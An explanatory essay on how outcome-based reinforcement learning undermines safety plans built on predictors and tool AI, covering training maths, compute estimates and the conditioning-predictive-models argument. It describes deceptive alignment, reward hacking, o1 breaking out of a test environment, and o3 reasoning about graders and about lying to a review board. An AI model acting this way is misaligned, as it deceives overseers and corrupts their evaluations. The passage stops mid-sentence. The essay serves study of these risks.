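# What heavy reinforcement learning does to safety plans built on predictors and tool AI

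## Predictors, tools, agents and the two stages of training

Several proposals in AI safety aim to get useful work out of advanced AI without building systems that pursue goals. They rely on models that estimate what is true, continue a text or answer a question, and they leave decisions and actions to people. Large language models seemed well suited to this because developers had long used nearly all of their training compute (computing power) to train models to predict text. Since late 2024, the leading developers have added more and more reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's outputs for what they achieve. To judge how this affects the proposals, we need a few definitions and a fairly exact picture of both kinds of training.

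Route planning illustrates the main terms. A program that takes a road and a departure time and returns "about 34 minutes" is a predictor. Its outputs are estimates of what is true or what comes next, and nothing selects them for their effects. A program that proposes a route to a destination is a tool, or tool AI. It returns information or a product on request and leaves the decision and the driving to a person. A self-driving car is an agent, a system that selects outputs or actions for the results it expects them to have, as when the car brakes to prevent a collision.

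"Tool" describes who acts, while "predictor" and "agent" describe how a system's outputs come about, so a system can be both a tool and an agent. If the designers of a roadside travel-time display kept adjusting it until traffic flowed smoothly, it might end up showing 50 minutes for a road that takes 34, because the inflated figure keeps cars away. The display is a tool by its interface, since it only shows numbers and the drivers still decide. But it produces those numbers for their effect on traffic, as an agent would. A chatbot raises the same difficulty because it returns only text, however it was trained.

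### Pretraining

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. In pretraining, the first stage, developers run the model over an enormous body of existing text and adjust its parameters to make this average as small as possible:

L = −(1/N) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here xₜ is the actual token at position t, p is the probability the model gave it, and N is the number of tokens. With natural logarithms, giving the actual token a probability of 0.5 produces a loss of 0.69 at that position, a probability of 0.01 produces a loss of 4.61, and a probability of 1 produces a loss of 0. Over many texts, the average loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each continuation occurs. A model trained only in this stage is called a base model.

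The source of the score is the important point for the safety proposals. Pretraining scores each guess against text that existed before training began. At each position, the model receives the author's real preceding words, even if its previous guess was wrong, and the loss compares its new guess with the author's real next word. No guess can change the text that follows, so pretraining gives an output no credit for steering what happens later.

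Goals still enter through the text itself. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, the computer scientist Bengio (2026) points out that people pursuing goals wrote the training data, so the patterns a model imitates reflect those goals. For example, a base model that continues a con man's letter will write the kinds of things a con man would write to deceive the reader.

For years developers improved models mostly by scaling up pretraining. The pretraining loss falls as a power law with model size, number of tokens and compute, and *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025) takes this pattern as its starting point. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, OpenAI scaled up pretraining by a factor of a million between GPT-1 and GPT-4.

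However, a model trained by imitation can fail when a small error puts it in a situation its training examples didn't cover. Understanding AI's *Reinforcement learning, explained with a minimum of math and jargon* (2025) describes a neural network that Stephane Ross trained around 2009, as a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, to copy his play in a kart-racing video game. Ross rarely left the middle of the road, so the network had few examples of how to get back there. One small error put the kart in an unfamiliar position, which made another error more likely, and the kart soon went off the track. Language models had the same problem on long tasks. In 2023 programmers ran GPT-4 in a loop to make it carry out whole projects, but it would make an early mistake, fail to correct it and lose track of the task. To learn to recover from its own mistakes, a model needs to make them during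 training.

### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning the model's own attempts take the place of the fixed text. The most fully described recipe comes from the Chinese company DeepSeek, where Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, used a method called group relative policy optimization. The model answers the same question several times. A scoring rule gives each attempt i a reward rᵢ. The algorithm then computes how far each attempt beat its siblings:

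Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

Finally, it adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of tokens in attempts with a positive A and lower it for tokens in attempts with a negative A.

Suppose a model attempts an arithmetic problem four times and earns rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean is 0.5. Every reward is 0.5 away from the mean, so the standard deviation is also 0.5, and the four values of A are +1, −1, −1 and +1. The update pushes up the probability of every token in the first and fourth attempts and pushes down the probability of every token in the second and third, whether or not that token helped. If the fourth attempt contains a blunder in its second line but still reaches the right answer, the blunder is reinforced along with the rest. Blunders turn up more often in failed attempts, so these accidents should partly cancel over thousands of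 groups, but the formula has no term that identifies them.

If only the first attempt had succeeded, the mean would be 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43. The success would get +1.73 and each failure −0.58, so the method reinforces a rare success more strongly than a common one. If all four attempts succeed, or all four fail, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question. The method therefore needs a model that already succeeds some of the time, which is why it came after pretraining and did not replace it.

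The reinforcement learning update strengthens whatever preceded a high reward. Unlike the pretraining loss, it compares an output with what a person wrote or with how the world is only to the extent that the scoring rule does. Bengio writes that researchers call the resulting systems goal-seeking because training pushes them to compute the effects of their actions and select the ones that lead to certain goals. He adds that words like "seek" are shorthand for a mechanism and imply nothing about consciousness.

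### Three kinds of reinforcement learning

The same update serves quite different rewards, and Bengio sorts current practice into training for alignment, for reasoning and for agentic work.

The oldest of these in language models is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Human raters pick the better of two responses, and developers train a second model to predict those choices and use its score as the reward. OpenAI invented the technique before it released ChatGPT in 2022. By 2025, according to Understanding AI, companies used it mainly to shape a model's manner and discourage offensive answers. The reward is a learned estimate of the raters' approval, which a response can earn by flattering or misleading them.

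In reasoning training, a program instead of a human judges the model's answers. It compares a final number with the known solution or runs the model's code against a set of tests. Rewarding a whole attempt by its final result is called outcome-based reinforcement learning. Models trained this way usually write a chain of thought, which is intermediate reasoning, before they answer. In DeepSeek's recipe, the correctness reward depends only on the answer, not on the content of the reasoning.

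In agentic training an attempt is a series of actions, such as searching, editing files or clicking through a website. In *A technical report on Composer 2*, Rush describes how the software company Cursor trained a coding model by large-scale reinforcement learning on end-to-end performance, in a close imitation of the environment where customers would use it. To train a model on banking websites, according to the newsletter Big Technology, developers build mock versions that account for almost every step a user might take, and then let the model act in them. The reward is still mostly for outcomes, so agentic training largely extends reasoning training. The main difference is that an agent's actions change its environment, whereas an attempt at a mathematics problem influences only its own later tokens. An agent that deletes a file at step 3 has to deal with the consequences at step 40,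 and the reward at the end is used to train the model on both steps.

### The DeepSeek-R1 recipe

DeepSeek began with DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model with 671 billion parameters pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Guo and colleagues first trained it into R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone, without showing it any worked examples. At each training step, the model attempted 32 questions 16 times each. It received a reward of 1 for a correct answer to a mathematics problem and 0 for a wrong one. A second reward covered format, mainly whether the model put its reasoning inside the designated markers. After 10,400 steps, its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, had risen from 15.6% to 77.9%.

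The attempts also grew longer. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as frequent, though no one had written a reward for using them. "Wait" was nearly absent early in training and spiked after step 8,000.

R1-Zero's output mixed Chinese with English and was hard to read, so the released model, R1, went through more stages of training. The team fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, then applied reinforcement learning with an extra reward for staying in one language. They used the resulting model to generate solutions, kept the correct ones, and fine-tuned again on about 800,000 samples, roughly a quarter of them unrelated to reasoning. A second round of reinforcement learning combined rewards from checkable problems with rewards from models of human preference.

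That last ingredient was added only for the final 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer exposure led to reward hacking, which means getting a high reward in a way the designers did not intend. Guo and colleagues show a run in which the helpfulness reward kept climbing while performance on programming contests fell. For the same reason, they did not use a neural network to score the reasoning tasks. The recipe includes little agentic training. The team did little reinforcement learning on software-engineering tasks because they take long to evaluate.

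### Measuring how far a model has moved

The usual measure of the change that training makes in a model's outputs is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a trained model P and a reference model Q it is

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log [P(x) / Q(x)],

summed over all possible outputs x. Take a question with two possible replies, yes and no. The reference model gives each a probability of 0.5, and the trained model gives yes 0.9 and no 0.1. The divergence is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5), or 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368. Two identical models have a divergence of zero. The order matters, since swapping P and Q in this example gives 0.511. The figure grows fast when the trained model favours something to which the reference gave almost no probability: if yes goes from 0.01 to 0.99, the divergence is 4.50.

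Many recipes subtract a multiple of this quantity, called the KL penalty, from the training objective. In R1-Zero the multiple was 0.001, and every 400 steps the team replaced the reference model with the latest version of the model being trained. After the first 400 steps, the penalty therefore measured drift from a recent copy rather than from the base model.

### How much of training is reinforcement learning

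Outsiders do not know what share of training compute goes to reinforcement learning in most of the leading models, but the share in earlier models is fairly clear. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that until around September 2024, most language models used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Post-training covers everything after pretraining, so reinforcement learning was at most about 1% of the total.

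DeepSeek has published the firmest compute figures for a well-known reasoning model. R1-Zero took 101,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip running for an hour), and the whole R1 project took 147,000. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) calculates that the R1-Zero run used 3.75% as much compute as pretraining. On the same basis, the whole project would come to about 5.5%. Outside estimates can be far off. Before DeepSeek published its hours, Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* relied on one of about 20%.

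Other disclosed figures vary widely. The same Epoch AI article puts the reinforcement-learning stage at under 1% of pretraining compute for Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra and under 0.01% for Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning. Both models were first trained on reasoning text produced by other reasoning models, so the low figures understate how much reinforcement learning contributed to them.

xAI's Grok 4 is at the other end. Palazzolo's *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* reports the company's statement that Grok 4 used ten times as much reinforcement-learning compute as Grok 3. TBPN Digest's *Grok 4 launches at the AI frontier, posting record benchmark scores* (2025) reports that Grok 4 used as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. The second claim is secondhand and deserves some caution.

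The 2026 figures do not settle how much training compute goes to reinforcement learning. Cursor says that 85% of the compute behind its Composer 2.5 model went into additional training and reinforcement learning on top of an open base model, but it does not separate the two. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) gives an unusually complete breakdown. The released reinforcement-learning run took 763 GPU-hours, against about 35,000 for continued pretraining and 17,205 for supervised fine-tuning, or 1.4% of the recorded hours, excluding discarded runs. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) estimates that the optimal share of compute for reinforcement learning rises from about 20% to 28% as models grow from 50 million to 680 million parameters. Those models are tiny, so extending the trend to frontier scale would be a guess.

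Even a published figure for reinforcement learning's share of training compute depends on the unit. Reinforcement learning uses much of its compute to generate attempts and some to score them (Wilhelm 2026, *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*), and generation uses chips less efficiently than pretraining does. Its share is therefore usually higher when measured in GPU-hours than in arithmetic operations. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, account for this gap in their cost estimates and note that companies rarely disclose how they divide their compute. OpenAI's best-known disclosure is a livestream graph with an axis that the presenters did not explain. Epoch AI interprets the graph as showing a tenfold increase in reasoning training from OpenAI's o1 model to o3.

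The amount of reinforcement learning used in training has still been rising since 2024, though the early pace could not last. Ord argues in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that the large increases were possible only because they started from a very low base.

Reinforcement learning can change a model substantially even when it is a small share of training. R1-Zero's run cost less than a twentieth as much as pretraining, and it raised the fraction of competition problems the model solved from about one in six to more than three in four.

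## The safety plans and what each assumes about training

The safety plans that rely on predictors and tools come from different periods and assume different kinds of system. The early plans assume software that programmers would write and could examine part by part. The later ones start from language models and base their case for safety on pretraining. The effect of reinforcement learning on a plan depends on which kind of system the plan assumes.

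### Tools, oracles and services

The tool proposal appeared in a charity review. People had repeatedly asked GiveWell, which evaluates charities for donors, to assess the Singularity Institute, a group trying to work out what goals a superintelligent agent should have. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) objected that the group had neglected a safer kind of machine, the tool.

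Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps. It scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and shows the best one, which the user can follow, adjust or ignore. In his account, an agent calculates which action would maximise some quantity, given a data set, and then takes that action. A tool does the same calculation but displays the action instead, along with its probable outcomes and the other options that scored well. Karnofsky thought that in nearly all existing software, programmers could separate the calculation from what follows it, and so leave out the execution. He saw no reason for such a program to deceive its user, because neither the calculation nor the display is an instruction to maximise anything.

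The proposal therefore assumes both that a person makes the final decision and that the display faithfully reports the calculation. The second assumption was easy to take for granted when a programmer would write the display code. In a language model, nobody writes that code, and the same parameters produce both the calculation and the text on the screen. Training adjusts those parameters together, so whatever it rewards in the text also shapes the report of the calculation.

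Leaving the actions to people is also a weaker safeguard than it looks. Gwern points out in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that so many drivers follow Google Maps that its directions change the traffic. Users also check a tool less when they trust it, and a summary of a plan can leave out a drawback that would have mattered to them.

An oracle is an AI that answers questions. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of asking one how best to stop global warming and getting back a plan. This looks just like a tool from the outside, but people who wrote about oracles usually assumed the system was an agent. Karnofsky read the 2012 paper on oracles by Armstrong, Sandberg and the philosopher Nick Bostrom as assuming an agent trapped in a box. Bostrom's worries, as Gwern lists them, make sense only for an agent: it might manipulate users into asking easy questions, or simplify the world to make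 questions about it easier to answer. Oracle plans rely on confining the oracle and checking its answers, or on giving it the right goal. Because they never assumed a system without goals, they depend less than the tool proposal on how developers train it.

Drexler's 2019 services model divides work among many AI systems with bounded tasks, instead of giving it to one general agent with open-ended aims. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes him as saying that he assumes concerns about dangerous agents are important. The model's main premise is that tasks stay bounded. A service trained with reinforcement learning could still meet this premise if the reward covered one narrow job and the habits it taught did not carry over to others. That is harder to arrange when one general model does translation, programming and research.

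### Simulators and pure language modelling

By 2022 there were real language models to reason about. Janus argued in *Simulators* that GPT, OpenAI's series of text predictors, is a simulator. The laws of physics govern both a falling rock and a scheming politician, but have no aims of their own. Similarly, one model can continue a con man's letter or a weather report, depending on the prompt. The con man has goals, but he is a character in the text (a simulacrum), and the model is the rule that determines what he does next.

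Janus made this conditional on the model being "inner-aligned", meaning that training produced a system that does the prediction task rather than one with some other aim that happens to predict well. The picture also applies only to models that learn by prediction. It doesn't cover what a model becomes after developers reward it for results.

In *AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety*, Brandes (2024) takes a similar view and advises developers to keep to pure language modelling. He first made this case in 2023 and repeated it when reports suggested that OpenAI had used reinforcement learning heavily in its o1 and o3 models. He argues that a model that mimics human writing is under only weak pressure to exceed human ability, and that it has no reason to lie strategically because its training never required it to plan ahead. He adds that if a system solves a hard problem by chaining many model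 outputs together, each output is still produced by predicting the next token, in language that people can read.

He uses "pure" loosely enough to allow elaborate software built around the model, as well as RLHF and other fine-tuning that doesn't greatly increase what the model can do. He objects to open-ended reinforcement learning meant to make the underlying model more capable. That training rewards planning, and it removes human ability as a natural stopping point. It also rewards a chain of thought for the answer it leads to, so text that looks like logical reasoning could carry extra information that only the model can use.

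A reasonable counterargument is that reinforcement learning would at least give overseers something to read. To reach a given level of ability, developers could train a much larger predictor that thinks internally, or a smaller model that learns through reinforcement to think in text. But this assumes developers will reach that level either way, and much of Brandes's case is for not building models that capable yet. He calls pure language models "relatively safe" and recommends staying with them for now.

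### Conditioning predictive models

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) sets out the most thorough plan for using predictors. The paper defines a predictive model as one that uses an internal picture of how the world works to estimate what a stream of data will contain. It compares the stream to the view from a camera. For a language model, the "camera" is the whole process that turns events into training text, from someone writing a web page to the developer filtering it. A prompt conditions the model by supplying an observation, and the model then predicts what else the camera would show in a world where that observation occurred.

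Hubinger and colleagues tried a small example on a GPT-3.5 model. When the prompt was the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem" (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend), the model wrote that no single solution existed, as most real documents with that title probably would. When the title presented the text as a technical report from ARC, an alignment research group, the continuation at least claimed to offer a solution. Hubinger and colleagues hoped to use more elaborate conditions to predict the research that people would write in favourable circumstances, and then to use that research to make later AI systems safe.

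The plan works only if training produces a predictor and not a model that merely behaves like one. Its proponents worry most about deceptive alignment, where a model has some other long-term goal and performs well in training only because that serves the goal. They compare a predictor with a deceptive model by how much information each would need. Both must contain detailed knowledge of the world to be capable, so they differ in how much information it takes to specify their goals.

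A model that really aims to satisfy human preferences must contain those preferences, which are very complicated, or at least a pointer to where they sit in its knowledge of the world. A deceptive model can contain a much shorter goal and work out during training what its overseers want to see. If training favours simple solutions, the deceptive model has an advantage. Most of that advantage disappears when the aim is prediction. Predicting the next token is hard almost entirely because it requires knowledge of the world, and a model with that knowledge needs very little extra information to represent the aim of giving the right token a high probability.

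Hubinger and colleagues found a weak point in their own argument. A predictor also needs a rule for which data stream it is predicting, and the rule has to work in unfamiliar situations. The simplest rule is to consider every possible source of the data, but one possible source is a simulation run by a hostile AI, which could then influence the predictions. A rule limited to physical sources takes more information to specify. A deceptive model can skip this rule and work out what to imitate as it goes, but it needs a way to track progress towards its goal. The comparison therefore depends on whether the predictor's rule is simpler than the deceptive model's way of tracking progress, and they have no measurement of either. They suggest keeping data collection as straightforward as possible so that the predictor's rule can be short.

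Pretraining also does little to develop two things that deception requires. One is situational awareness, a model's understanding of what it is and how it fits into the world, which helps little in predicting most text. The other is concern for the future, because a deceptive model behaves well now to get a later payoff. Pretraining does not reward a model for influencing what happens later.

Neither gap in the incentives is permanent. Knowing how AI companies collect text and build models improves some predictions, so sufficiently capable models should eventually become situationally aware. A model also needs machinery for long-term planning to predict people, who plan years ahead, even if it uses that machinery only for prediction. Hubinger and colleagues warn that reinforcement learning can make situational awareness more useful and makes the planning machinery more likely to start serving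 the model's own aims.

### The human ceiling

Even a perfect predictor would become less safe as the requested work got better, because it would be more likely to predict an AI as the author. In 1990, an exceptionally strong chess game almost certainly came from exceptional human players, but by 2022 it almost certainly came from a computer. Similarly, a model asked for brilliant research may predict that an AI wrote it, and if that AI is malign, the output will be the model's best guess at what a malign AI would write.

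A little arithmetic shows how quickly this happens. Let q be the probability the model gives to a malign superintelligence already existing, and p the probability that people would produce the requested text without one. Assume, as Hubinger and colleagues mostly do, that such an AI could fake any evidence in the prompt. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the AI is the author is

q / (q + (1 − q)p)

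For example, if q is 1 in 1,000, the probability of an AI author is about 1% when p is 1 in 10, 50% when p is 1 in 1,000, and 99% when p is 1 in 100,000. Careful conditioning can help by describing a world where powerful AI is less likely, such as one where a disaster has destroyed the chip factories. But a hidden AI could also have faked the evidence of the disaster, so unlikely conditions soon become counterproductive.

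Hubinger and colleagues therefore put the ceiling at what a group of highly capable people could achieve under perfect conditions in, say, five years. They offered the plan only for models below that ceiling. They hoped that these would include the first models able to transform the world, which could then help to align stronger ones.

This hope depended on where a model's abilities come from. In January 2023 they could still write that developers spent the vast majority of training compute on pretraining, and they guessed that fine-tuning brought out existing abilities rather than adding entirely new ones. They already saw a serious problem with chains of thought. Under their plan, written reasoning has to be a prediction of how a trustworthy person would reason. But a model's strengths and weaknesses differ from a person's, so the best way for it to break up a problem may not be a human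 way, and reasoning like a human could make it perform worse.

### The conditioning hypothesis

By 2023, developers had already trained the leading chatbots with RLHF, so these were no longer base models. Hubinger and colleagues needed to explain what RLHF does to a predictor. The hopeful explanation is the conditioning hypothesis, which holds that the model is still a predictor after RLHF, but now predicts text that meets some condition.

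Under the hypothesis, some rewards correspond to a clear condition. If a model that predicts camera images earns 1 when the frame contains a cat and 0 when it doesn't, maximising the reward is equivalent to predicting on the condition that a cat is in the frame. The condition is less clear when the reward is for images that people find beautiful. Training on that reward might produce predictions of a more beautiful world, of whatever one rater likes, or of work by someone seeking that rater's approval. All of these could earn the same reward, so even if the hypothesis is true, developers may not know which condition they have imposed.

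Hubinger and colleagues called the hypothesis "plausible, but uncertain" and told two stories of how it could fail.

In one scenario, training repurposes machinery the model already has. Suppose developers reward a predictor for being helpful. At first it predicts what a very helpful agent would write, which involves representing the whole agent, including its manner, mistakes and planning. The reward doesn't depend on most of this, so gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the parameters, can remove everything except the agent's core planning process and connect that process directly to the output. The planning process then selects what the model writes, rather than helping to predict what an agent would write.

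The other story is about how much information it takes to store the condition. A prompt supplies the condition from outside, but reinforcement learning has to build it into the parameters, and a full specification of the right sort of helpful assistant could be long. An agent with a simple goal of its own might take less information. It could work out what behaviour earns a high reward and produce that behaviour so that training preserves it. If training tends to find the simplest system that scores well, it finds the agent. The simplicity argument then works against the predictor, because plain prediction was simple only when the parameters didn't have to store a condition.

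How worrying this is depends on how much a model's starting point matters. If training mostly modifies what is already there, a model that starts as a predictor has a fair chance of remaining one. Developers can make this more likely by mixing ordinary pretraining into the reinforcement learning or by adding a KL penalty. Korbak and colleagues linked this penalty mathematically to Bayesian updating. If training arrives at the same simple solution from almost any starting point, starting with a predictor helps much less.

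Hubinger and colleagues suggested testing whether the base model can be prompted to do everything an RLHF model does. They also suggested asking the RLHF model about being shut down or acquiring money and comparing its answers with people's. Answers far more agentic than a typical person's would be evidence that the model isn't simply predicting a person. But it might still be predicting an unusually driven character, and a deceptive model could give reassuring answers, so such questions cannot prove that a model is safe.

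The hypothesis was also specifically about RLHF. To extend it to outcome-based reinforcement learning, one would have to say that the model predicts something like "text that solves this problem", a condition that does not mention a human author.

### The argument that agents outcompete tools

The oldest objection to these plans is that people wouldn't stick with tools, even though they might be safer. Gwern argues this on two grounds, economics and intelligence.

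The economic argument is that the faster and better an AI gets, the more its owner gains by removing the person who approves each action. If human oversight takes up half the time of every decision in a trading system, even an infinitely fast algorithm can only double the system's speed. Something like this happened in "advanced chess", where people play with the help of programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By around 2007, games were increasingly decided by human mistakes, some as trivial as a misclick, and people now mostly prepare the openings.

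In the part about intelligence, Gwern goes further and argues that agents will also be better at answering questions. A system that can choose which data to study, how long to think and which experiment to run next will learn more efficiently than one that can't make these choices. He also gives a short proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool, because an agent can always refrain from acting and so behave as a tool. He notes that this assumes the agent has enough data to learn when acting is useless.

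The proof does not show which kind of system takes fewer resources to build, so it establishes less than it seems to. Many of the supporting examples also concern choices inside a computation or a training run, such as which part of an image to examine or which data to learn from. A program can make those choices without selecting its answers for their effects on people. Hubinger and colleagues accept that a competent predictor has to manage its own time and attention, perhaps by planning, but they worry that it might come to treat the rest of the world as another resource for making predictions.

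For some years, a simpler reply was that training on fixed text was the best known way to turn compute into intelligence, and that an agent could be a thin layer on top of a large predictor. R1-Zero weakens this reply because reinforcement learning improved its mathematics with little compute, using questions that require no action beyond writing. Gwern's second argument predicts gains of this kind.

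Karnofsky answered the pressure of competition differently, writing that someone who releases an agent to get ahead of rivals is already ignoring ordinary caution and would probably ignore any theory of safe goals as well. Security measures that stop people from launching unsafe agents would help instead. This is a fair defence of the claim that tools are safer, but it means the tool plan depends on someone enforcing the restriction. Brandes conceded in 2024 that he had perhaps been too optimistic about how much effort companies would put into building better systems around existing models instead of making the models more capable.

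Even an honest tool with no stake in the result could recommend that it be turned into an agent. *Tools want to become agents* gives the example of asking a tool for the best plan that uses the resources its owner controls. Those resources include the tool itself, so the best plan may be to let it act.

More recent versions of the objection rely less on what buyers prefer and more on what training produces. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the online companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that AIs tend to become more driven as developers train them to be more effective, whether or not anyone asked for an agent. Its examples include OpenAI's o1, which broke out of its test environment to fix a broken test. If this is right, a company that chose to sell only tools could still end up with agents behind the interface.

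If it is right, it weakens some plans more than others. In the table below, "scored per token" means training compares each token with existing text, and "no stake in results" means nothing in training selects outputs for their effects.

| Plan | Scored per token | Imitates humans | Readable reasoning | No stake in results | People take the actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool AI | Not needed | Not needed | Needed, as a faithful display of options and scores | Needed | Needed |
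| Oracles | Not needed | Not needed | Useful for checking answers | Not needed; the plan expects a goal and tries to contain or design it | Needed |
| Bounded services | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed | Needed only beyond the assigned task | Not always needed |
| Simulators | Needed | Partly; most of the characters come from human text | Not needed | Needed for the model, though its characters may have goals | Not needed |
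| Pure language modelling | Needed, apart from light fine-tuning | Needed | Needed | Needed | Not needed |
| Conditioning predictive models | Needed for most of the model's abilities | Needed | Must be a prediction of human reasoning | Needed | Needed; people apply the predicted research |

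## Which assumptions outcome rewards break and which survive

Some of these plans' assumptions are about the training signal, and they fail more or less by definition once the signal changes. Assumptions about the trained model are harder to judge because the evidence is mixed and comes from a handful of studies, some of them on small or older models.

### Credit for later results

Pretraining gives a token no credit for what follows it, and outcome-based reinforcement learning does. For one attempt at a question x, with tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, the basic update to the parameters is proportional to

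A × Σ ∇ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here A measures how much better the attempt scored than the others in its group, and ∇ log p is the direction to move the parameters to make token yₜ more likely. Since A is computed from the final result and multiplies the whole sum, every token gets the same credit.

Suppose people begin a certain type of proof with induction 70% of the time and with contradiction 30% of the time. A well-trained base model begins its proofs in about the same proportions, because it learned to match human text. Suppose it completes 20% of its induction proofs correctly and 60% of its contradiction proofs. Its overall success rate is then 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.6, or 32%. If a correct proof earns a reward of 1 and an incorrect one earns 0, attempts that begin with contradiction score 0.28 above the overall average, and those that begin with induction score 0.12 below it. Reinforcement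 learning therefore makes the model begin with contradiction more and more often, even though the reward depends only on whether the proof is correct and people still begin with contradiction 30% of the time.

The training process selects which openings the model uses. The update would be the same whether the model has learned to foresee where each opening leads or has just picked up a habit of starting a certain way.

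Strictly speaking, RLHF had already broken this premise, because it also rewards whole responses. In the comments under *AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety*, a critic asked Brandes why he accepted RLHF but objected to training on hard problems. Brandes answered that planning ahead helps a model much more with solving complex problems than with writing a passage that a user will like. This difference is plausible, though it is only one of degree.

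Another commenter pointed out that companies were using reinforcement learning to get correct answers, not to accomplish things in the world, so the usual worries did not fully apply. Brandes agreed that training on mathematics was much less dangerous than training on real-world tasks, though still more dangerous than plain language modelling. He worried that real-world training would soon become common, and the agentic training that Cursor and others now describe is a big step in that direction.

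The premise that training scores each token separately doesn't hold for any model with substantial outcome-based training. A narrower version still holds for models trained only on self-contained problems, because their rewards depend on the final answer an attempt reaches and not on anything that answer causes afterwards.

### Human text as a ceiling

Brandes was right that outcome rewards remove human ability as a limit, since a checker rewards a correct answer whether or not a person could have found it. That doesn't show that reinforcement learning has taken models past the abilities they got from pretraining, and one well-known study found that it had not.

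*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a measure called pass@k. A model attempts a problem k times and passes if at least one attempt is correct. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of passing is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

This measure can reverse the ranking of two models. For example, a base model might solve problem A in 10% of attempts and problem B in 2%, while a trained version solves A in 90% and never solves B. With one attempt per problem, the trained model averages 45% and the base model 6%. With 256 attempts, the base model is almost certain to solve both problems, while the trained model still solves only A.

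Yue and colleagues found this kind of reversal in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. On the Minerva benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters overtook its trained version and led by about 9% at k = 128. In one training run, single-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. The model had become more reliable on problems it could already solve but had lost some of the rarer solutions.

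A base model given hundreds of attempts might guess some answers by luck. To check, the team read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest questions the models solved in GSM8K, a set of math word problems. The base model had at least one sound chain of thought for 24 of 25 questions, and the trained model for 23 of 25. The base model also assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions, but that comparison covered only two competition problems.

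These results fit the guess by Hubinger and colleagues that fine-tuning mostly brings out abilities the model already has. They give less support to the assumption of a human ceiling on performance. A plan that relies on that ceiling needs a model that usually writes what people would write. A model that answers every question as well as its base model's best attempt out of 200 draws on the same abilities as the base model, but it could perform far above the typical human author. The base model can match it in practice only if something can pick the one good attempt out of the 200.

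The study is also from April 2025, and its reinforcement-learning runs were small. Yue and colleagues left open whether much more training could take a model beyond the abilities of its base model. They suggested trying continued scaling and many-step interaction with an environment, and developers have since pursued both.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) claims that reinforcement learning can take a model beyond its base if the training follows a curriculum, which usually means a planned progression of difficulty. In DeepSeek's method, a question that every attempt gets wrong teaches the model nothing, so training on very hard questions mostly reinforces solutions the model could already find. Starting with easier questions could help because the model may improve until it occasionally solves a hard one, and it can then learn from the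 hard questions too.

The incentive behind the ceiling has failed, and the claim that abilities come from pretraining has weakened. That claim held up well in the models Yue and colleagues tested, but it would be unwise to base a safety plan for current models on their results.

### Effects on the grader

Pretraining doesn't score a base model's output by the reaction it gets. Reinforcement learning always uses a grader, which may be a test script, another model or a person, and reinforces whatever the grader scores highly. This does little harm if the grader is sound, as when it rewards only the right answer to a mathematics problem. If the grader has flaws, a model can score higher by working out what the grader checks.

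*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, OpenAI, 2026) studies how this develops. The paper uses "metagaming" to mean reasoning about how a scenario is graded, rewarded or overseen, when those mechanisms lie outside the scenario's story. In one test, a model fills in a survey privately and then gives a copy to a safety review board that can deny it upgrades. In one chain of thought, the model noted that it could lie because the board could not check the copy, then raised the possibility that a hidden evaluation would compare the two versions.

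The study followed OpenAI's o3 through part of its reinforcement learning for capabilities, before any training for safety. The researchers ran saved versions of the model on alignment tests that were not part of this training. The share of attempts in which the model remarked that it seemed to be in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%. On capability tests that share stayed at zero, but metagaming in the broader sense rose on both kinds of test.

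Longer reasoning does not explain the increase. In a test where the model could falsify a log, metagaming rose steadily while the length of the reasoning stayed about the same. Incentives did affect the increase. In another test, the researchers told the model that it was being evaluated and that scoring above a threshold would block its deployment. Over training, it reasoned more and more about being evaluated. This did not happen when they reversed the rule so that scoring below the threshold would block deployment. The model also searched its surroundings for a grader more often as training went on.

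This is good evidence that outcome rewards can teach a model to think about its graders. The evidence that they teach it to misbehave is more mixed. Over the same period, the rate of misaligned actions rose in some alignment tests and stayed at a similar high level in others, such as the survey, while successful reward hacking in the training environments remained very rare. Some of the results also fit the conditioning hypothesis, because a model that only predicted "attempts that got full marks" could be expected to write about marking.

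OpenAI then gave o3 further training, including alignment training, before release. Schoen and Nitishinskaya compared the version at the end of the capability stage with the released model:

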